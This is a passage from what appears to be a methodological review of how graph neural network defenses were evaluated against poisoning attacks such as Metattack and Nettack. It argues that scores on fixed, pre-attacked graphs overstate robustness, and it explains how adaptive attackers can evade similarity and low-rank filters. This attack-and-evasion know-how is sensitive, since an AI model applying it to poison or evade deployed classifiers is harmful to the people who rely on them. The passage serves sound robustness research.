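Elastic GNN scored 70.5% on Cora at 20%, 10 points above GCN and 3 below Pro-GNN. Liu and colleagues left other defenses out of their comparison because they were studying the effect of the new smoothing method, which they suggested combining with existing defenses. They overstated one result when they wrote that every variant of their model beat GCN and GAT by significant margins at every rate. On Polblogs at 5%, GAT scored 83.7% and their five variants scored between 78.7% and 83.0%.

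STABLE has the highest Cora score of the period. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Representations Make A Stronger Defender*, first delete edges between nodes with dissimilar features. They then train a network without labels to describe each node, and use those descriptions to remove more edges and add new ones between similar nodes. For the attacks, the STABLE code repository tells users to install DeepRobust and generate their own Metattack graphs with a script. It also lists different settings for each perturbation rate, which a real defender would not know. (For SimP-GCN, Jin and colleagues had used the same settings at every rate on a given dataset.)

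The table gives each defense's accuracy on Cora under Metattack, in percent. For the last column, Li and colleagues tested all five defenses themselves.

| Defense | Source of its attacked graphs | 20%, original paper | 25%, original paper | 20%, STABLE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-GNN (2020) | Made for the paper, then released | 73.3 | 69.7 | 64.4 |
| GNNGuard (2020) | Own transfer attack | 71.4 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
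| SimP-GCN (2020) | Not stated | Chart only | Chart only | 68.9 |
| Elastic GNN (2021) | Probably the released graphs | 70.5 | Not reported | 69.6 |
| STABLE (2022) | Own transfer attack | 77.8 | Not reported | 77.8 |

At a 25% perturbation rate, the best score rose from 60.8 for Jaccard-GCN to 69.7 for Pro-GNN and then 72.9 for GNNGuard. However, the Pro-GNN and GNNGuard scores come from different attacked graphs, as do the scores of 73.3 for Pro-GNN and 77.8 for STABLE at a 20% rate.

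The last column shows how much that matters. Pro-GNN scored 9 points lower when Li and colleagues tested it, while Jaccard-GCN rose from 65.7% in the Pro-GNN paper to 73.1%. Pro-GNN's 8-point lead over Jaccard-GCN in its own paper thus became a 9-point deficit. The undefended GCN scored about 60% in both papers, so the two attacks were equally strong by the usual measure. The reversal could come from different flips, a different split or different tuning, and the published scores alone can't separate these causes. Tuning is plausible, since a GitHub user had already failed to reproduce Pro-GNN's published Cora score on the released 25% graph.

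On Polblogs at the 20% rate, even the undefended GCN's score differed, from 51.3% in the Pro-GNN paper to 68.5% in the STABLE paper. Tests labeled "Metattack, 20%" could therefore differ in difficulty unless the papers used the same graph.

Li and colleagues seem to have mixed old and new results on Pubmed. Their five Pro-GNN scores and standard deviations are identical to those Jin and colleagues had published for Pro-GNN without the feature term. Their other Pubmed rows differ from the earlier paper's.

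STABLE's lead is easier to judge within its own paper. On Cora at 20%, it beat the runner-up, Jaccard-GCN, by 4.7 points. At 5%, Elastic GNN was slightly ahead, with 82.0% to STABLE's 81.4%. Neither comparison includes a features-only model. The 62.1% from the Pro-GNN paper is a rough guide, but it comes from a particular split and may not apply here.

### What the authors claimed

Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN against Metattack, Nettack and random edges, and concluded that it is "able to defend various types of adversarial attacks". They called this desirable because "attackers can adopt any kinds of attacks to fool the system". But none of the three attacks took Pro-GNN into account, and an attacker free to choose any attack could use one that does. Zhang and Zitnik called GNNGuard "a powerful GNN defender against adversarial poisoning". Jin and colleagues were more careful about SimP-GCN,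 writing that it can be robust to "existing adversarial attacks".

Li and colleagues claimed in their abstract that STABLE "successfully defends against various attacks". They later defined their setting as one in which the attacker has the same data as the defender but does not know the defense. Their experiments are relevant evidence for that setting, but one of their arguments for the design holds only in that setting. They described training without labels as "relatively reliable because the objective is not directly attacked". That is true for Metattack, which targets a classifier's loss, but an attacker who knew about STABLE could target the new objective instead.

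The tables showed each new method ahead of the last, so few readers would have examined such definitions closely. DeepRobust's documentation refers users to the Pro-GNN paper for various models' performance on the released graphs, which made that paper's scores the natural reference point. Mujkanovic and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks later eliminated much of the reported gains, wrote that a "cursory reading of the literature" suggested a lot of progress.

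*All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), which introduced SVD-GCN, did at least test an attack aimed at its own defense. Entezari and colleagues built LowBlow, an attack whose changes are low-rank, so that SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation would keep them. LowBlow reduced accuracy, but its changes were noticeable. Making them unnoticeable made the attack high-rank again, and SVD-GCN removes high-rank changes.

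This was a better test than a transfer attack because it was based on how the defense works. But its reassuring result depended on requiring the attacker to stay unnoticed. Mujkanovic and colleagues limited only the number of flips, and they broke SVD-GCN.

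## What accuracy on a fixed attacked graph can prove

A score on a pre-attacked graph is an upper bound on robust accuracy, like the result of any other attack. But defense papers mostly reported differences between scores, such as Pro-GNN's 22-point lead over the undefended GCN on Cora. The difference between two upper bounds does not bound the true difference. It can be larger or smaller, or have the opposite sign. When the attack targets the undefended model, the error usually favors the defense.

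### The slack in a reported gain

Let $g$ be the undefended GCN and $\tilde A_g$ the graph that an attacker produced by attacking it. For any model $f$, let $\mathrm{acc}(f, \tilde A)$ be its test accuracy after training on the graph $\tilde A$, averaged over the randomness of training. The fixed-graph score is then $S(f) = \mathrm{acc}(f, \tilde A_g)$. The amount by which it exceeds the model's robust accuracy $R(f)$ at the same budget is the slack, $s(f) = S(f) - R(f) \ge 0$. Since $S = R + s$ for both the defense $d$ and the undefended model,

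$$\underbrace{S(d) - S(g)}_{\text{reported gain}} = \underbrace{R(d) - R(g)}_{\text{true gain}} + \underbrace{s(d) - s(g)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

The attacker chose the flips to hurt $g$, so $s(g)$ tends to be small. It is rarely zero, because the search is greedy and uses a linearized surrogate instead of the GCN in the results tables. Nobody searched for flips that hurt $d$, so $s(d)$ can be large. This happens whenever the defense blocks these flips but remains vulnerable to others.

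*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defined the same gap for image classifiers, using loss instead of accuracy, and called it a model's obscurity to an attack. The gap is as hard to compute as robust accuracy, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If that attack cuts the defense's accuracy to $a$, then $s(d) \ge S(d) - a$.

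In one test by Uesato and colleagues, every term is known. The defense compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. On images computed to fool the undefended classifier, accuracy was 0% without the defense and 15% with it. They then attacked the compression and the classifier together, and the defended accuracy also fell to 0%. Accuracy cannot go below zero, so $R(g)$ and $R(d)$ are both 0 and the entire 15-point gain was slack.

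### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the budget allows only four graphs, and the defense deletes links between papers with few words in common. The attacker targets the GCN and releases graph B.

| Graph | GCN accuracy | Defended accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: no changes | 83 | 82 |
| B: links between papers with no shared words | 58 | 72 |
| C: a better attack on the GCN, which the greedy search missed | 55 | 68 |
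| D: links between papers on different topics that share some words | 64 | 49 |

On graph B the defense leads by 14 points. The GCN's worst case is graph C, so $R(g) = 55$ and $s(g) = 3$. The defense's worst case is graph D, so $R(d) = 49$ and $s(d) = 23$. The reported gain of 14 is therefore a true gain of −6 plus a bias of 20. Anyone who tested only on graph B would recommend the less robust model.

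A defense can be less accurate than the GCN because its filter also deletes genuine links. Suppose a paper has four genuine neighbors and the filter removes three of them. If the attacker adds a neighbor whose link survives the filter, that neighbor is one of two instead of one of five, so it has more influence on the prediction.

This has happened with real defenses. Uesato and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which a network that cleaned the images helped against an attacker who didn't know about it. But the combined system was more vulnerable than the classifier alone when the attacker knew about the cleaning network. Mujkanovic and colleagues later found graph defenses that did worse than a GCN under adaptive attack.

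### When the bias vanishes or reverses

The bias is zero when both models have the same slack. This could happen if the defense has the same weak points as the GCN, so that the same flips are about equally close to the worst case for both. Running a strong attack against each model separately is a more dependable way to keep the bias small, because it makes both slacks small.

The bias reverses when the flips work better against the defense than against the GCN. This can happen by accident if the attack on the GCN is weak, or because the attacker used a surrogate that resembles the defense. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) showed in *Defense That Attacks* how much the surrogate matters for image classifiers. Their defense was adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. They attacked four small models that had been trained normally and the same four trained adversarially,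 then tested the resulting images on eight larger models of each type. The table gives the larger models' average accuracy in percent.

| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets | Apparent gain from the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 | +15.21 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58 | 13.16 | −13.42 |

Both rows use the same target models, original images and budget, so the true gain is the same in both. The 28.6-point difference comes entirely from slack. Neither figure is the true gain, and the first row more closely resembles testing on the released graphs.

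Accuracy on a fixed attacked graph also can't reliably rank two defenses, because the attacker targeted neither of them and the result could overstate either one's robustness more than the other's. Their order can therefore change on a new attacked graph even if their robustness hasn't. This is one possible reason why the ranking of Jaccard-GCN and Pro-GNN reversed between the Pro-GNN and STABLE papers.

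The features-only MLP is a better reference point. Its accuracy is the same on every graph in $\Phi(A)$, so its slack is exactly zero and

$$S(d) - S(\text{MLP}) = R(d) - R(\text{MLP}) + s(d).$$

The bias here is $s(d)$, which is never negative, so a defense's true lead over the MLP is at most its measured lead. Pro-GNN's measured leads on the citation networks at the 25% rate were 3 to 8 points, so its true leads on the same splits can be no larger than that, apart from training noise.

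### Failing and passing

A low score on a fixed attacked graph can prove that a defense is weak, because the defense's robust accuracy can't exceed that score ($R(d) \le S(d)$). On the 25% Cora graph, SVD-GCN scored 10 points below the features-only model, which ignores the citations. This one graph is therefore enough to prove that SVD-GCN's worst-case accuracy at this budget is lower than the features-only model's.

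Merely failing to beat the GCN is slightly weaker evidence. If $S(d) \le S(g)$, the true gain is at most $s(g)$, which is unknown but probably small.

A high score proves much less. On Cora at the 25% rate, the number of ways to choose the flips has more than 4,800 digits, and the test covers only one of them. Training the defense 10 times instead of once gives a more precise estimate of $S(d)$ but no information about $s(d)$. Adding randomly altered graphs would not help much either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred random samples can be enough to estimate an average but not a worst case.

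Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) also point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to find only one way past a defense, while the defender has to show that there is none. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

Passing a test is evidence of a strong defense only to the extent that a weak one would have failed. A filter that removes the released flips will pass even if other flips can get through it, so its pass is almost no evidence about those other flips. Even a varied set of attacked graphs can miss a weakness. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that SVD-GCN would partly pass a test on their own collection if the graphs computed against it were left out, although their adaptive attack breaks it completely.

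Passing a test is stronger evidence when the defense could easily have failed it. Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained image classifier directly, first with a method that followed its gradients and then with one that used no gradients. Its accuracy was 47% under the first attack and 51% under the second. Only 0.2% of images withstood the first attack but not the second. The two strong attacks on the defended model therefore found nearly the same errors, though this does not prove that the measured accuracy is close to the worst case.

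### What had already happened in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers had encountered the same problem before the pre-attacked graphs were released. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting attacked images and defeated all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of the attacked digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. Five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

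A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which give gradient-based attacks no useful direction. Harmful changes to the images still existed, but standard attacks could not find them. The researchers worked around this, for example by replacing a step that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation. They fully broke six of the seven defenses and partly broke the other.

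The closest parallel to testing on fixed attacked graphs is the high-level guided denoiser, which won a 2017 competition by withstanding more than 100 attacks from people who had no access to it. Its original "white-box" test was a transfer attack, computed on the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues reproduced that test and measured 75% accuracy. When they attacked the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. So even with a hundred attacks, measured accuracy can be 75 points too high if none of them targets the defended model.

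Image researchers changed their methods in response. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all 13 of the recent defenses they examined, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one, so even accuracy under an adaptive attack can overstate a defense's robustness.

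That paper appeared in February 2020, three months before the release of the pre-attacked graphs. The comparison is limited because image attackers usually make small changes to pixels after training, while Metattack adds or removes edges before training. The inequality $S(d) \ge R(d)$ holds in both fields, but we can't use the image results to determine how much $S(d)$ exceeds $R(d)$ for graph defenses.

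### The case for transfer tests

The best argument for transfer tests is that real attackers seldom have the model. Mujkanovic and colleagues, who advocate adaptive attacks, accept that transfer attacks matter for security because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and data. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) call transfer attacks the most realistic threat, arguing that companies guard their models' weights and can limit how many queries a user makes. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

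Researchers can legitimately restrict a robustness claim to attackers with limited knowledge, as long as they state the restriction. Carlini and colleagues agree that a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. They also say that anyone trying to break a defense should stay within the stated limits on the attacker.

But a limited-knowledge attacker can still choose a surrogate. Let $H$ be the set of surrogates that such an attacker might plausibly use, including the GCN. The defense's accuracy against the most damaging of them is

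$$R_H(d) = \min_{h \in H} \mathrm{acc}(d, \tilde A_h), \qquad R(d) \le R_H(d) \le S(d).$$

The fixed-graph score can therefore be too high even for this narrower claim. An attacker with no access to the model cannot check which surrogate works best, so the average accuracy over $H$ might be a fairer measure than the minimum. Estimating either requires attacks from several surrogates.

$H$ should also include defended models. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender cannot expect to keep the method secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a standard rule in security. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, like an encryption key, but a published algorithm is neither. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner included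 such attackers only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they later regretted not making that clear.

Knowing the type of defense can be enough to defeat it. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the attacker knew the method but not the trained model, and trained a copy on half of the training images. 98% of the attacks computed on the copy also worked on a model trained on the other half.

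An attacker on a graph may need even less guesswork. To make a Metattack graph, the attacker must already have the links, the features and the training labels. Training Pro-GNN or Jaccard-GCN as a surrogate requires no other data, and Pro-GNN's code was public. An attacker who could not train such a surrogate would probably not run Metattack either, since it differentiates through 100 training steps for every flip. Crude changes, such as the random edges that Jin and colleagues also tested, are a better model of that attacker.

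Attackers who know nothing about a defense can still guess that there is one. Fenaux and colleagues tried nine attacks on 163 image classifiers, crafting them on a separate set of 18 surrogate models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best attack from an undefended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended models by 4.61 points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. The defended surrogate's degree of robustness made little difference.

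They then treated the choice as a game in which neither side knows whether the other is using a defended model. The attacker's best strategy was to always use a defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, and to use one 96% of the time on ImageNet, a larger image dataset. The choice of defended surrogate may also matter, since *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports stronger transfer only when the systems share a sensitivity that comes from making them robust.

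In a good limited-knowledge test, researchers would state what the attacker knows, then compute new attacks on an undefended model and on several published defenses, including a separately trained copy of the one under test. Image researchers had begun running similar tests by 2020, when *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defenses against attackers who adapted to them without full access. For graphs, the collection from Mujkanovic and colleagues does include attacks on seven defenses. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still relies mostly on GCN surrogates, although it adds one attack on the defended model itself. Each file in the 2020 release of attacked graphs comes from a single undefended surrogate, so using several files changes the budget or the dataset but does not add an attacker who suspects a defense.

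## Regularities in the attacked graphs that a defense can exploit

Because the released graphs all come from attacks on an undefended surrogate, their flips are similar. Most add links, mostly between papers on different topics. Researchers noticed such patterns early and built defenses around them. They then tested the defenses on graphs from the same attacks, which reliably contained the same patterns.

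### New links between unlike papers

In their review of attacks and defenses, Jin and colleagues counted the edges that Metattack had added and deleted. They apparently ran new attacks instead of using the released files, since the undefended GCN scored 38% on their Cora graph at a 25% perturbation rate and 47.5% on the released one.

| Dataset | Edges flipped | Added | Deleted | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
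| Cora | 5% | 226 | 27 | 89% |
| Cora | 25% | 981 | 287 | 77% |
| Citeseer | 5% | 181 | 2 | 99% |
| Citeseer | 25% | 743 | 174 | 81% |
| Polblogs | 5% | 732 | 103 | 88% |
| Polblogs | 25% | 2,500 | 1,678 | 60% |

Attackers prefer adding links to deleting them partly because they have more to choose from. On Cora, they can add about 3.1 million links but delete only 5,069. An added link also tends to do more harm. If a paper has three neighbors on its own topic and one on another, 20% of what the GCN averages is off-topic, counting the paper itself. Adding another off-topic neighbor raises that to 33%, while deleting an on-topic neighbor raises it only to 25%. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for an idealized graph with two topics and the same number of links for every node. They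 also ran Metattack on a dense artificial graph, where it still mostly added links.

Zügner and Günnemann sorted Metattack's changes to Cora-ML by topic. Links added between topics made up 71.4% of the changes, links added within a topic 9.4%, links deleted within a topic 15.3%, and links deleted between topics 3.9%. So 88% of the added links join different topics. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that only about 20% of the genuine links in Cora do so.

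Joining papers on different topics distinguishes the attacker's links from genuine ones, but barely from random ones. If seven topics were equally common, 86% of randomly chosen pairs would also be on different topics. The difference in topic doesn't explain the damage either. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with DICE, a simple attack that uses the true topic of every paper to add random links between topics and delete random links within them. With 5% of the edges changed, DICE raised a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for Metattack.

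A defender doesn't know the topics of the test papers but can compare their words. Wu and colleagues gave the example of node 200 in Cora-ML, a paper with three links. Nettack deleted its link to a paper whose Jaccard similarity to it was 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with it.

They then took another node, which a GCN misclassified with 99.8% confidence after a Nettack attack, and let the model learn a weight for each link during training. The model now classified the node correctly, with 91.2% confidence, and most of the links it had given low weights joined papers with little in common. They concluded that they could skip learning the weights and just delete links between dissimilar papers, as Jaccard-GCN does. GNNGuard, SimP-GCN, STABLE and the feature term in Pro-GNN all use the same clue.

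### Rank and singular values

The designers of SVD-GCN looked for a pattern in the adjacency matrix itself. Any such matrix is a sum of simple layers,

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of layer $i$. Layers with large singular values describe broad structure, such as a large group of papers that cite one another, and layers with small ones add detail. The rank is the number of layers with a nonzero singular value.

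In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues plotted a graph's singular values before and after Nettack attacks and found that mainly the small ones had changed. They attributed this to Nettack affecting few nodes, which makes its changes small compared with the graph's regular structure. Their defense, SVD-GCN, therefore keeps only the $r$ largest singular values and their vectors. On Citeseer, this cut Nettack's success rate from 98% to 36%.

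They also estimated when the method should work. If the attacker makes $n$ flips, all of them at one target, the largest singular value of the change is $\sqrt n$. With Nettack's original budget of $d+2$ flips for a node with $d$ links, the attack should therefore disappear if

$$\sqrt{d+2} < \sigma_r.$$

For a target with 20 links, $\sigma_r$ would have to exceed $\sqrt{22} \approx 4.7$. Fewer than 1% of Citeseer's nodes have more than 20 links, so the rule covers nearly all targets. However, Entezari and colleagues noted that attacks on better-connected nodes might get through.

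This reasoning is weak because it treats the attack's layers as separate from the graph's own. If the attacker chooses links that fit the strongest layers of the clean graph, SVD-GCN keeps those links even if there are only a few.

Metattack also raises the rank of the adjacency matrix. In the review by Jin and colleagues, the rank for Cora rose from 2,192 to 2,321 at a 25% perturbation rate. Pro-GNN's low-rank term is meant to reverse this kind of change. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) still started from the observation that Nettack and Metattack mostly affect the small singular values.

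Adding links at random also raises the rank, so a higher rank is not a sign of a clever attack. DICE, which picks its links at random, raised Cora's rank to 2,271. The topology attack, another gradient-based method, raised it to 2,456. One cause is that two papers whose only link is to the same third paper have identical rows in the matrix, which lowers the rank by one. Almost any new link to either paper makes the rows differ.

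### Flips around the training papers

Li and colleagues, who developed STABLE, measured where Metattack's flips fall in the graph. On Cora at the 5% rate, with 10% of the papers in the training set, 13 of the 253 flips were between two training papers, 238 were between a training paper and another paper, and only 2 involved no training paper. If the flips had been distributed like the original links, about 205 would have involved no training paper.

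Their explanation starts with a paper's average features over itself and its neighbors, $\tilde x$. A GCN learns how $\tilde x$ relates to the topic $y$ in the training papers, so it makes mistakes if the relation is different in the test papers. They defined this distribution shift as

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x \mid y=c)\,\|\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x \mid y=c)\right),$$

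where $C$ is the set of topics and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A fixed number of flips changes the average of a small group more than that of a large one. With a small training set, the cheapest way to create a shift is therefore to change the training papers' neighborhoods.

Two experiments by Li and colleagues support this. In the first, they made the flips between training and test papers one-way. The attack did more damage than the original when only the training papers received information through the flips, and was much weaker when only the test papers did. In the second, they varied the size of the training set. The table shows the density of Metattack's flips on Cora at the 10% rate, where 1 means flips are as common as original links in a given part of the graph.

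| Share of papers used for training | Between two training papers | Between a training paper and another | No training paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 |

With half of the papers in the training set, the pattern nearly disappears, and with 90% it reverses. The released graphs all use a 10% training set, so they show only the pattern in the first row. The location of the flips also depends on the attack. With PGD, the method behind the topology attack, the flips stayed around the training papers even when those papers made up 90% of the graph.

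Based on this pattern, Li and colleagues advised defenders to clean up only the links around training papers. On Cora at the 20% rate, this raised Jaccard-GCN's accuracy from 73.1% to 74.6% and GNNGuard's from 72.0% to 75.9%. On the clean graph, it raised Jaccard-GCN's accuracy from 81.8% to 83.0% and GNNGuard's from 78.5% to 82.6%. The gains are about as large without an attack as with one, so most of the benefit probably comes from leaving genuine links elsewhere alone.

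On these graphs, leaving the other links unchecked does little harm, because only 15 of the 1,013 flips are among them. An attacker who knew about the restriction could put all 1,013 flips among those links. The same paper points out that a poisoning attacker can always choose to alter only the test papers' surroundings, as in an evasion attack.

### The same attack as clue and test

In each of these cases, researchers examined an attack, found a property that its links share, and designed a defense to remove or discount links with that property. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that several of the defenses they studied were designed this way, often from a single attack such as Nettack. If the test then uses the same attack, its result is largely predictable. For example, researchers who have already seen that most of the attacker's links join dissimilar papers can predict that a similarity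 filter will remove most of them.

The test still shows how much accuracy the defense loses by deleting genuine links and how much harm the remaining flips do. It can't show whether an attacker could have done similar damage with links that lack the property.

Wu and colleagues, for example, tested Jaccard-GCN on 40 nodes per dataset with Nettack and three gradient-based attacks, the same four attacks that had given them the idea for the filter. On Cora-ML, an undefended GCN classified at most one of the 40 nodes correctly after each attack, while the filtered version classified between 24 and 31 correctly. They took this as a sign that all the attacks select similar edges, and called the defense "attack-independent". But all four attacks targeted an undefended GCN, which could explain the similarity just as well.

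Results from the review by Jin and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters, even when no attack takes the filter into account. The table gives accuracy on Cora, in percent, at the 25% rate. The undefended GCN scored 83.1% on the clean graph. The last column gives the share of the GCN's lost accuracy that the filter recovered.

| Attack | Links added | Links deleted | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | Gain | Loss recovered |
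|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 981 | 287 | 38.4 | 64.6 | 26.1 | 58% |
| Topology attack | 1,269 | 0 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 8.3 | 40% |
| DICE | 625 | 642 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 1.2 | 15% |

(Some rows in the review's accuracy tables appear under more than one dataset, probably by mistake, but these do not.)

With the same budget and dataset, the filter gains 26 points under Metattack and 1 point under DICE. Part of the difference is that Metattack does more damage, which leaves more to recover, but the filter also recovers a smaller share of the damage under DICE. DICE deletes as many links as it adds, and a filter cannot restore deleted links. The filter looks best under Metattack, the attack used for all the global-attack graphs in the 2020 release.

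### A filter for papers with no shared words

A rough count shows what such a filter removes from an attacked graph and what it misses. Suppose it deletes every link between two papers with no words in common. The 5% Metattack graph of Cora described above has 226 added links, is missing 27 original ones, and still has the other 5,042. Suppose also, using percentages invented for illustration, that 80% of the added links and 4% of the remaining original ones join papers with no shared words. The right-hand column is for an attacker who also adds 226 links and deletes 27, but adds only links that pass the filter.

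| | Attacker unaware of the filter | Attacker who respects the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Links added | 226 | 226 |
| Added links that the filter deletes | 181 | 0 |
| Added links that remain | 45 | 226 |
| Original links that the attacker deleted | 27 | 27 |
| **Flips still in effect** | **72** | **253** |
| Original links that the filter deletes | 202 | 202 |

In the left-hand column, the defended model trains on a graph with 72 flips, while the undefended GCN trains on one with all 253. The filter has in effect cut the perturbation rate from 5% to 1.4%. In the right-hand column, the filter removes none of the flips but still removes about 202 genuine links.

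The attacker in the right-hand column has plenty of choice. About 3.08 million pairs of Cora papers have no link. How many of those pairs share a word depends on the vocabulary, but the conclusion is the same for a wide range of assumptions:

| Unlinked pairs with no shared words | Links that pass the filter | Candidates per flip in the 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,540,000 | 6,100 |
| 90% | 308,000 | 1,200 |
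| 99% | 30,800 | 120 |

Even if the filter blocked 99% of the pairs, the attacker could choose from more than 30,000 new links and would need only 253. The filter might still help if the links that pass it did much less harm, but most of them would then have to join papers on the same topic. The evidence suggests they don't. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Jaccard-GCN itself, the pairs of papers they flipped were on the same topic about as often as in their attacks on an undefended GCN. They concluded that word overlap is a poor way to detect links between topics.

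Some attack designers had already built such rules into their methods. The attacker in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) cannot link two nodes whose Jaccard similarity is below a threshold, because a simple filter would delete the link. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) covers attackers who add fake nodes instead of changing links between existing ones. Its method penalizes changes to the graph's homophily so that defenses based on similarity cannot easily spot the new nodes.

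### Patterns that change with the target

A defender could argue that some patterns are unavoidable. A GCN averages over neighbors, so an attacker has to supply misleading neighbors, and any successful attack might therefore look much the same. If that were true, a defense built on the pattern would work against every attacker, and it wouldn't matter that the pattern was found in the same attacked graphs used to test the defense.

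Mujkanovic and colleagues provided a way to check this by attacking each of seven defenses directly and recording which links their strongest attacks changed.

| Pattern in attacks on an undefended GCN | Strong attacks on particular defenses |
|---|---|
| Most flips add links | Still true for every defense, but deletions were unusually useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC |
| Flipped pairs are mostly on different topics | Equally true for Jaccard-GCN, less so for SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC |
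| Linked papers have few words in common | Reversed for GNNGuard, where the attacker linked papers with very similar words |
| Global attacks favor nodes with few links | Reversed for SVD-GCN, where the attacker used nodes with very many links |
| Small singular values change most | For SVD-GCN, the large ones changed more and the small ones less |

A pattern can come from the target model, as the preference for poorly connected nodes does. *GUARD* (2022) reports that on Cora and PubMed, three attacks computed on a surrogate mostly linked their targets to nodes with at most two links. A GCN gives well-connected neighbors less weight, and counts each node's self-link as one of its links. If the target has four links after the attack, a new neighbor that had one link before gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 3} \approx 0.26$, and one that had 20 gets $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 22} \approx 0.10$, so the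 poorly connected node is the better choice for the attacker. An attack on SVD-GCN instead needs links that survive when the weaker layers are removed. Links to well-connected nodes are more likely to survive, since those nodes dominate the strongest layers.

The spectral pattern doesn't hold for every attack, even on an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that some effective attacks also changed the large singular values, and they questioned the strategy of suppressing the small ones.

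Other structural clues are just as uncertain. Zügner and Günnemann saw no clear difference between Metattack's links and genuine ones in node degree or in edge betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths run through a link. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports significantly higher betweenness for the attackers' links and recommends such measures for detecting attacks. The two findings may be compatible, because the later study compared averages, which can differ even when most individual values overlap. But a detector has to judge individual links, and all these measurements come from attacks that were not designed to evade detection.

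Two patterns held up best in the direct attacks. Attackers mostly added links, and many of the pairs of papers they linked or unlinked were on different topics. This evidence covers only seven defenses and two small citation networks, but both patterns have plausible general explanations. A defender can't observe either pattern directly, because a poisoned graph doesn't show which links are new, and the topics of the test papers are what the model is supposed to predict. Defenders have to rely on measurable stand-ins, such as shared words, node degree and singular values, which attackers can measure too.

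## The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Defense papers up to 2021 used different attacks, splits and attacked graphs, so their scores were hard to compare. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), Zheng, Zou and colleagues introduced GRB, a public leaderboard that tests every defense against every attack under the same rules. They argued that researchers had rarely compared attacks and defenses under equal and realistic conditions, and that earlier rankings relied on very few attacks. Some defenses also needed too much memory for large graphs. GRB fixed many of these problems, but its stronger attacks are still built against a surrogate model and then transferred to the defense. Other researchers soon found that a small change to such attacks could make some strong-looking defenses less accurate than a model that ignores the edges.

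### The KDD Cup contest

GRB's forerunner was a contest in the 2020 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition. The two share a dataset, a type of attack and one of their creators, Xu Zou. THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University, released the contest's data and many of the entries as *GIAAD*.

The graph has 659,574 papers and 2,878,577 citation links, and each paper has 100 features computed from its title. Teams had the topics of 609,574 papers and had to predict the topics of the other 50,000. Attackers could not change existing papers or links, but they could carry out an injection attack by adding up to 500 fake papers with up to 100 links each. These limits allow 50,000 new links, enough for one to every test paper. Attackers could also give the fake papers any features with absolute values of at most 2.

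THUDM released 28 attacks and the top 12 defenses. A defense's score was its average accuracy under the three attacks that hurt it most, and an attack's score was the average accuracy of the three defenses that resisted it best. This was already a tougher test than evaluating defenses on a single attacked graph.

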